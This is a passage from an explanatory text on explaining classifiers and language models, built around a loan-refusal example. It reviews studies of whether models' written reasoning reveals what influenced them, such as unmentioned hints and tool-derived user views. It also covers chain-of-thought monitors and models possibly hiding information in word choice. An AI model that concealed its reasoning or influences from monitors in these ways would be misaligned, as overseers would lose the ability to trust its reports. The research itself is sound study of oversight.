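Documents that a model retrieves can also influence its answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, gave 15 models information about a user's views, such as their politics, and asked for advice on a related question. When the advice matched those views, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the information came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The models also recorded it less often when they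 had to infer the user's views from raw emails or notes. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap between tools and messages. A lender whose model looks up an applicant's documents therefore has extra reason to doubt that the model's reasoning lists everything that influenced it.

### Whether leaving something out makes an account false

*CoT Is Not Explainability*, a 2025 paper from the University of Oxford, argues that a model's written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, because it often differs from the computation behind the answer. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses false accounts with incomplete ones. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so any account in a few sentences has to leave things out. When Zaman and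 Srivastava let models generate more text, the share that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings, which suggests that length is part of the problem. But an incomplete account can still mislead, as when a refusal letter leaves out the factor that decided the case.

The hint test also misses two kinds of unfaithful reasoning that Davies and Bearman (2026) describe in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A model may need to generate the text to reach its answer, even though the words don't describe what it is computing. Researchers can look for this by changing or deleting steps and seeing whether the answer changes. A model could also hide information in its choice of words, in which case rewording the text without changing its meaning should make its answers worse. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish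 about their models and found that none reports a full set of such tests.

### When a model has to write to get the answer

The hints in these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that written reasoning is much more informative when the model can't do the task without it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models math problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took several steps to work out. One was an email exchange about a brainteaser, and the answer to the problem was the brainteaser's solution plus 4. If a model solved the problem with the clue, it had almost certainly used it.

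METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning. Only three had text that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the hint test's, because text that works through a clue passes even if it never mentions that there was one. Under the stricter standard, the models weren't reliably faithful even with hard clues.

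METR also had another language model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which the first model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it hadn't. However, METR used unusual prompts to make the models rely on the clues, and these prompts may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

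Later models show a similar pattern. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave 11 models hints that pointed to wrong answers. With simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap. When following the hint took a calculation, the gap was at most 5 points, and models that followed it usually showed the calculation. Dhoot notes that the experiment can't show whether models ignored the harder hints because they couldn't work them out silently or because they were less inclined to follow them.

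Models also differ in what they need to write down. Most of the models in Dhoot's study had to write out the steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also found that the model can do a "greatly expanded" range of tasks without any written reasoning.

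METR's argument is least reassuring for quick classifications, such as whether a film review is positive or whether an applicant scores at least 5 points, because a capable model can often make them without writing anything. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on sentiment and mathematics problems, removing one sentence of their reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. The test can miss sentences that matter, because if two sentences make the same point, removing only one of them would not change the answer. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model used the reasoning it wrote.

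### Teaching a model to find sufficient reasons

When a program can check every input, researchers can score an explanation exactly instead of asking another model to judge it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues did this in *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) with a policy that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions, such as sending a file to an outside address. Each request has ten features, which can combine in 124,416 ways.

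The language model receives one request and the decision, but not the policy's rules. It has 30 turns to find a minimal sufficient reason. In each turn, it can query the policy's decision on an altered request, test whether a set of features is sufficient, or give its final answer. An answer is exact if it is a minimal sufficient reason, and merely sufficient if it is sufficient but includes unnecessary features, as a list of all ten would.

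Without special training, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an exact answer 58% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it to drop unnecessary features raised this to 75%. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on worked examples of the deletion algorithm, which tests features one at a time. The table compares the small model with Haiku, which was given the extra instruction throughout, on the policy the small model was trained on and on three public policies it had never seen.

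| Model | Training policy: exact | Training policy: sufficient | New policies: exact | New policies: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 148 examples | 69% | 100% | 40% | 98% |
| Small model, 2,000 examples | 92% | 98% | 48% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

On the new policies, the small model's answers nearly always guaranteed the decision, but about half of them included unnecessary features. The model had learned a routine of about ten checks, one for each feature of the training policy, and it still made ten checks on a policy with only three features. The title's phrase "procedure without judgment" refers to how the model repeats the pattern of the deletion algorithm without reliably choosing the right check or using the result to shorten its answer.

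Rewarding exact answers didn't fix this. Arunkumar and colleagues took another copy of the small model, which had learned from the work of larger language models, and trained it further by trial and error. Its exact answers rose only from 53% to 56%, which could easily be chance, and it began to use all 30 turns on sufficiency checks. An earlier version of the reward gave more credit for sufficiency, but it led the model to pad its answers, raising the average number of unnecessary features from 0.5 to 2.

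These results come from one small model and mostly from one hand-written policy. The deletion algorithm gets every case right with ten checks, so nobody needs a language model for this task. But the experiment shows that a model's final answer may not be minimal even after the model runs thirty correct checks, so a reader has to check the answer too.

### Checking a written account

The practical rule is to restate a written account as a claim about what the model would do, and then test that claim. Suppose the refused applicant gets a letter that says, "We refused your application because you do not have a steady income." This could mean several things:

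| Possible meaning | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone without a steady income is refused | Look for an exception | False: someone who lacks only an income scores 6 |
| A steady income would have reversed this decision | Change that answer and run the classifier again | True: the score rises to 7 |
| The lack of income cost the applicant more points than any other answer | Read the score table | True: it cost 3 points, and the account and home cost 1 each |

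If the letter said only that the lender had considered the applicant's overall circumstances, no one could test that explanation, because it would fit any decision.

A language model has no score table to read, but people can still test its explanation by changing the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) describes a moral dilemma in which GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was short and plausible, but the second answer showed that the model didn't follow it consistently.

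Explanations like this are still a useful source of claims to test. Across 18 models, Mayne and colleagues found that reading a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to similar questions, removing 11% to 37% of their errors. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five models making predictions.

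A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one test of its explanation may not be enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) recommends accounting for this variation when testing explanations. If a lender's model approves an applicant after one answer on the form changes, the lender should run both versions of the form several times to find out whether the change caused the approval.

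## Choosing a form of explanation and testing it

A lender may have to explain the same classifier to an applicant, a programmer and a regulator. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that an explanation that works for a regulator asking why someone was denied a loan may not work for a data scientist debugging the model.

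### Matching the form to the purpose

**Contesting a decision.** The applicant needs to know which of their data settled the decision and what would have changed it. A sufficient reason answers the first question and a counterfactual answers the second. Suppose the refused applicant has had the same account for ten years, but the lender's records don't show it. The sufficient reason lists the missing account, so the applicant can spot the mistake, and correcting it raises the score to 5. A counterfactual about buying a home would not have revealed the mistake. Feature scores don't reliably answer either question, because a feature can score high without having helped to settle the decision, and its score can't reliably predict the effect of changing it. A handful of items is about the limit, because the applicant has no training and EU law requires the explanation to be concise.

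A developer looking for a fault needs possible causes more than guarantees, because they can test each one by changing the data or the model. Influential training cases can point to good candidates, as the four children's records did for Koh and Liang's hospital model. A saliency map that highlights the right object doesn't show that the model is sound, since some maps look much the same after the model's weights are randomized. A developer can test dozens of possible causes, so the length of the list matters less than whether the real cause is near the top.

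An auditor judging a whole model can rely on a score table or rule list if it is the model itself. A surrogate can mislead the auditor. The three-rule list that matches the lender's model on 94% of possible applicants would approve the applicant the model refused. Local explanations are also weak evidence about the whole model, especially if the company chose them. Auditors can spend days on a long document, and a program can search one that nobody could read. If even that is impractical, they can test specific claims, such as that an applicant's district never affects the decision.

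**Certifying behaviour near an input.** An engineer who wants to show that a traffic-sign classifier tolerates small changes in lighting needs a proof that covers every such change, because even thousands of random tests can miss a rare failure. VeriX and similar methods provide such a proof, holding some pixels fixed while the others vary within a limit. Nobody has to read the proof, so a few hundred fixed pixels are tolerable, but fewer are better because the proof then covers more inputs. In the best case, no pixels are fixed and all of them can vary within the limit.

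### The forms side by side

The refused applicant has low debt and no past defaults, but no steady income, long-held account or home. With five features, every form of explanation takes little computation, so the table describes how much each form takes for larger models.

| Form | Explanation of the refusal | Size | Guarantee | Computing cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient reason | No steady income, account or home | 3 features | Refusal for everyone who lacks all three | One check per feature; each can be very slow for a neural network | Runs to hundreds of features |
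| δ-sufficient reason, δ = 0.8 | No steady income | 1 feature | Refusal in 13 of 16 equally likely cases | Sampling is fast; finding the smallest set is usually hard | Real applicants differ from the assumed ones |
| Whole model | Score of 4, with 5 needed | 5 weights and a cutoff | Exact for all applicants | None if the model is a score table | Most models are far longer |
| Surrogate | Three rules for approval | 3 rules | None for this decision | Training a second model | Contradicts the real decision, as it does here |
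| Shapley values | Income −0.37; account and home −0.20 each; defaults and debt +0.13 each | 5 numbers | Scores add up to the change in average output | Doubles with each feature unless estimated | Readers take a score as the effect of a change |
| Counterfactual | A home would have reversed the decision | 1 change | Approval if nothing else changes | One run to check; finding the smallest change can be hard | Something else does change, such as debt |
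| Similar cases | Three of the five nearest borrowers repaid | 5 cases | None | One comparison per stored case | Suggests the opposite decision, as it does here |
| Written account | "You do not have a steady income" | 1 sentence | None | One run of a language model | Sounds right but is false or ambiguous |

None of these columns shows whether a reader would understand the classifier better afterwards.

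### The prediction test

One way to find out is to see whether the explanation helps someone predict what the classifier will do. Researchers call this simulatability. A reader predicts the classifier's labels for some inputs, first without explanations and then with them, and the difference in accuracy is the gain. Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

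If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points and the normalised gain is 30%, because the reader makes 30% fewer mistakes. A negative gain means the explanations misled the reader.

The result depends heavily on the test inputs. Someone who knows only the refused applicant's sufficient reason can be certain about three of the other 31 possible applicants and has to guess the rest, so the explanation would do badly on a random selection of applicants even though it is true. Someone with the score table would get all 31 right. Mayne and colleagues test predictions on real records that differ from the explained one in at most two features. Inputs that differ too much from the explained one test general knowledge instead. For example, a model's explanation that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea doesn't help a reader predict the model's answer about the weight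 of a dollar bill.

Hase and Bansal (2020) set out four controls in *Evaluating Explainable AI*:

- Explain some inputs and test on others, because an explanation often gives away the label of the input it explains.
- Compare with readers' accuracy after seeing the same examples without explanations, since examples alone can teach people a lot.
- Make the classifier wrong on half of the test inputs. Otherwise, someone predicting a classifier that is 95% accurate can score 95% by giving the correct answers.
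- Make readers answer every question, so that a method can't do well by applying to only a few easy cases.

### Tests with human readers

Hase and Bansal applied these controls in tests with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews and census records. Some tests used new inputs, and others used altered versions of inputs that had already been explained. The table shows the change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

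| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Path to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on census records and prototypes on altered inputs gave statistically significant gains. With 20 comparisons, about one would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The uncertainty ranges were also wide (about 2 to 20 points for LIME on census records), so the study can't rule out useful gains from the other methods.

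A short explanation can fail when the input changes. For one film review, Anchors gave the word "bittersweet" as enough to make a positive label very likely. The altered review had "teary" instead, so the explanation no longer applied, and readers could not tell from it that the label would change. Students rated the combined explanations among the best, but the researchers found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

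Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied length more directly, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants saw apartments in New York and predicted a model's estimate of each one's value. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same model predictions. People predicted the two-feature model best when they could see its weights. But in an analysis the researchers had not planned, people who saw all eight weights did worse than those who saw none, even though eight numbers and a sum are a complete and exact explanation, and a short one by most standards.

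Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests the weights had distracted people from the apartment.

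Length may matter less for other tasks. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to pick the more accurate of two models.

Cau and Spano (2025) compared four forms of explanation for loan decisions in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. Their 288 participants each decided eight applications. Some worked alone, some saw only an AI's recommendation, and the rest also saw similar cases, Shapley values, a rule from Anchors or three counterfactuals. The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications. No form improved accuracy significantly at the threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set in advance. Counterfactuals came closest (*p* = 0.015), although participants found them harder to understand than Shapley values.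 The study measured how well people made loan decisions, which is a different skill from predicting the AI and one that an applicant doesn't need in order to understand a refusal.

### Tests with language models as readers

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to read the explanations. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built an automated test called ALMANACS, in which GPT-4 predicts how two small language models will answer yes/no questions. The questions cover 12 topics, such as hiring and moral dilemmas, and have no objectively correct answers, so GPT-4 can't predict the models' answers from factual knowledge alone. For each test question, GPT-4 receives ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, but no explanation for the test question itself. The test questions include details that never appear in the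 examples.

The score measures the gap between predicted and actual probabilities, and 0 is perfect. Without explanations, the average gap was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With feature scores, written explanations or contrasting examples, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second. No method reliably reduced the gap averaged over all topics.

GPT-4 could use a good explanation when it had one. Mills and colleagues built an artificial model that added up points, as the lender's does. A rough description of this model reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.30, and its actual weights reduced the gap to 0.16. Ten people who answered some of the same questions also got no clear overall benefit from the explanations of the real models, though some explanations helped them on the hiring questions.

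Mayne and colleagues' more positive results, with gains of 4 to 11 points for newer models, are consistent with this. Their readers saw an explanation of a nearly identical question, while the readers in ALMANACS had to generalise from explanations of other questions. A model's explanation of one decision may help someone predict a similar case without revealing much about the model as a whole.

A language model can also do well on a prediction test without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that, on several datasets, language models that saw only the task and the label names matched over 70% of a classifier's outputs. Always giving the correct label would have matched 50%, so the language models were making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed little.

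Replacing the label names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" prevents this shortcut but creates another. An "explanation" that only named the hidden class beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including an empty explanation like this as a comparison and using several language models as readers. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the reader sees explanations of the test inputs themselves. A written explanation could give away the label, so the paper uses only lists of input features.

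Gains for a language model may also not carry over to people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Reading GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On a similar task, language models' accuracy rose by about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the model. Their predictions matched the people's only about 60% of the time.

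### When explanations increase trust in wrong answers

An explanation can do harm if it raises people's confidence faster than their understanding. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

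| What came with the AI's answer | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement in both columns. Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although people opened them only about a quarter of the time. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. These explanations gave facts in support of an answer and didn't describe how the model reached it, but they are the kind most chatbot users see.

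Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found much the same with classification in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Given predictions from GPT-4o, 320 participants judged whether people had high incomes or whether students would pass a course. Written explanations made participants follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, even though they learned after every decision whether they had been right.

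In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned how far to trust an assistant only when they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. An applicant who is refused a loan gets no such feedback, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid it.

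Many people also barely read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people's predictions of which students would drop out of university. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of those who received it didn't follow it. In that case, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on.

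*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of mind by 12%. A specific citation, like a link to a source, gives the reader something to check.

### Judging an explanation someone else supplies

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that it refuses 81% of people without a steady income. An adviser could check this explanation in four steps:

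1. **Work out what it claims.** Here the claim is that the lack of an income usually leads to a refusal, not that an income would have reversed this decision.
2. **Ask which inputs it covers.** The claim might cover every possible input, small changes to one input, or the people who actually apply. The 81% comes from tossing a coin for each of the other features, so the share among real applicants could be much lower.
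3. **Find out what the lender left out to make it short.** Here it left out the missing account and home, which turn the 81% into a certainty. In other cases it might be the smaller feature scores, the other counterfactuals or the definition of a concept.
4. **Ask which test it passed.** A guarantee needs a proof or a check of every case, and a counterfactual needs a run of the model on the changed input. A claim that an explanation helps people understand the model needs a prediction test with the controls above. Good ratings from readers are not enough. If the lender has done no test, the adviser can ask it to count its real decisions on applicants without a steady income.
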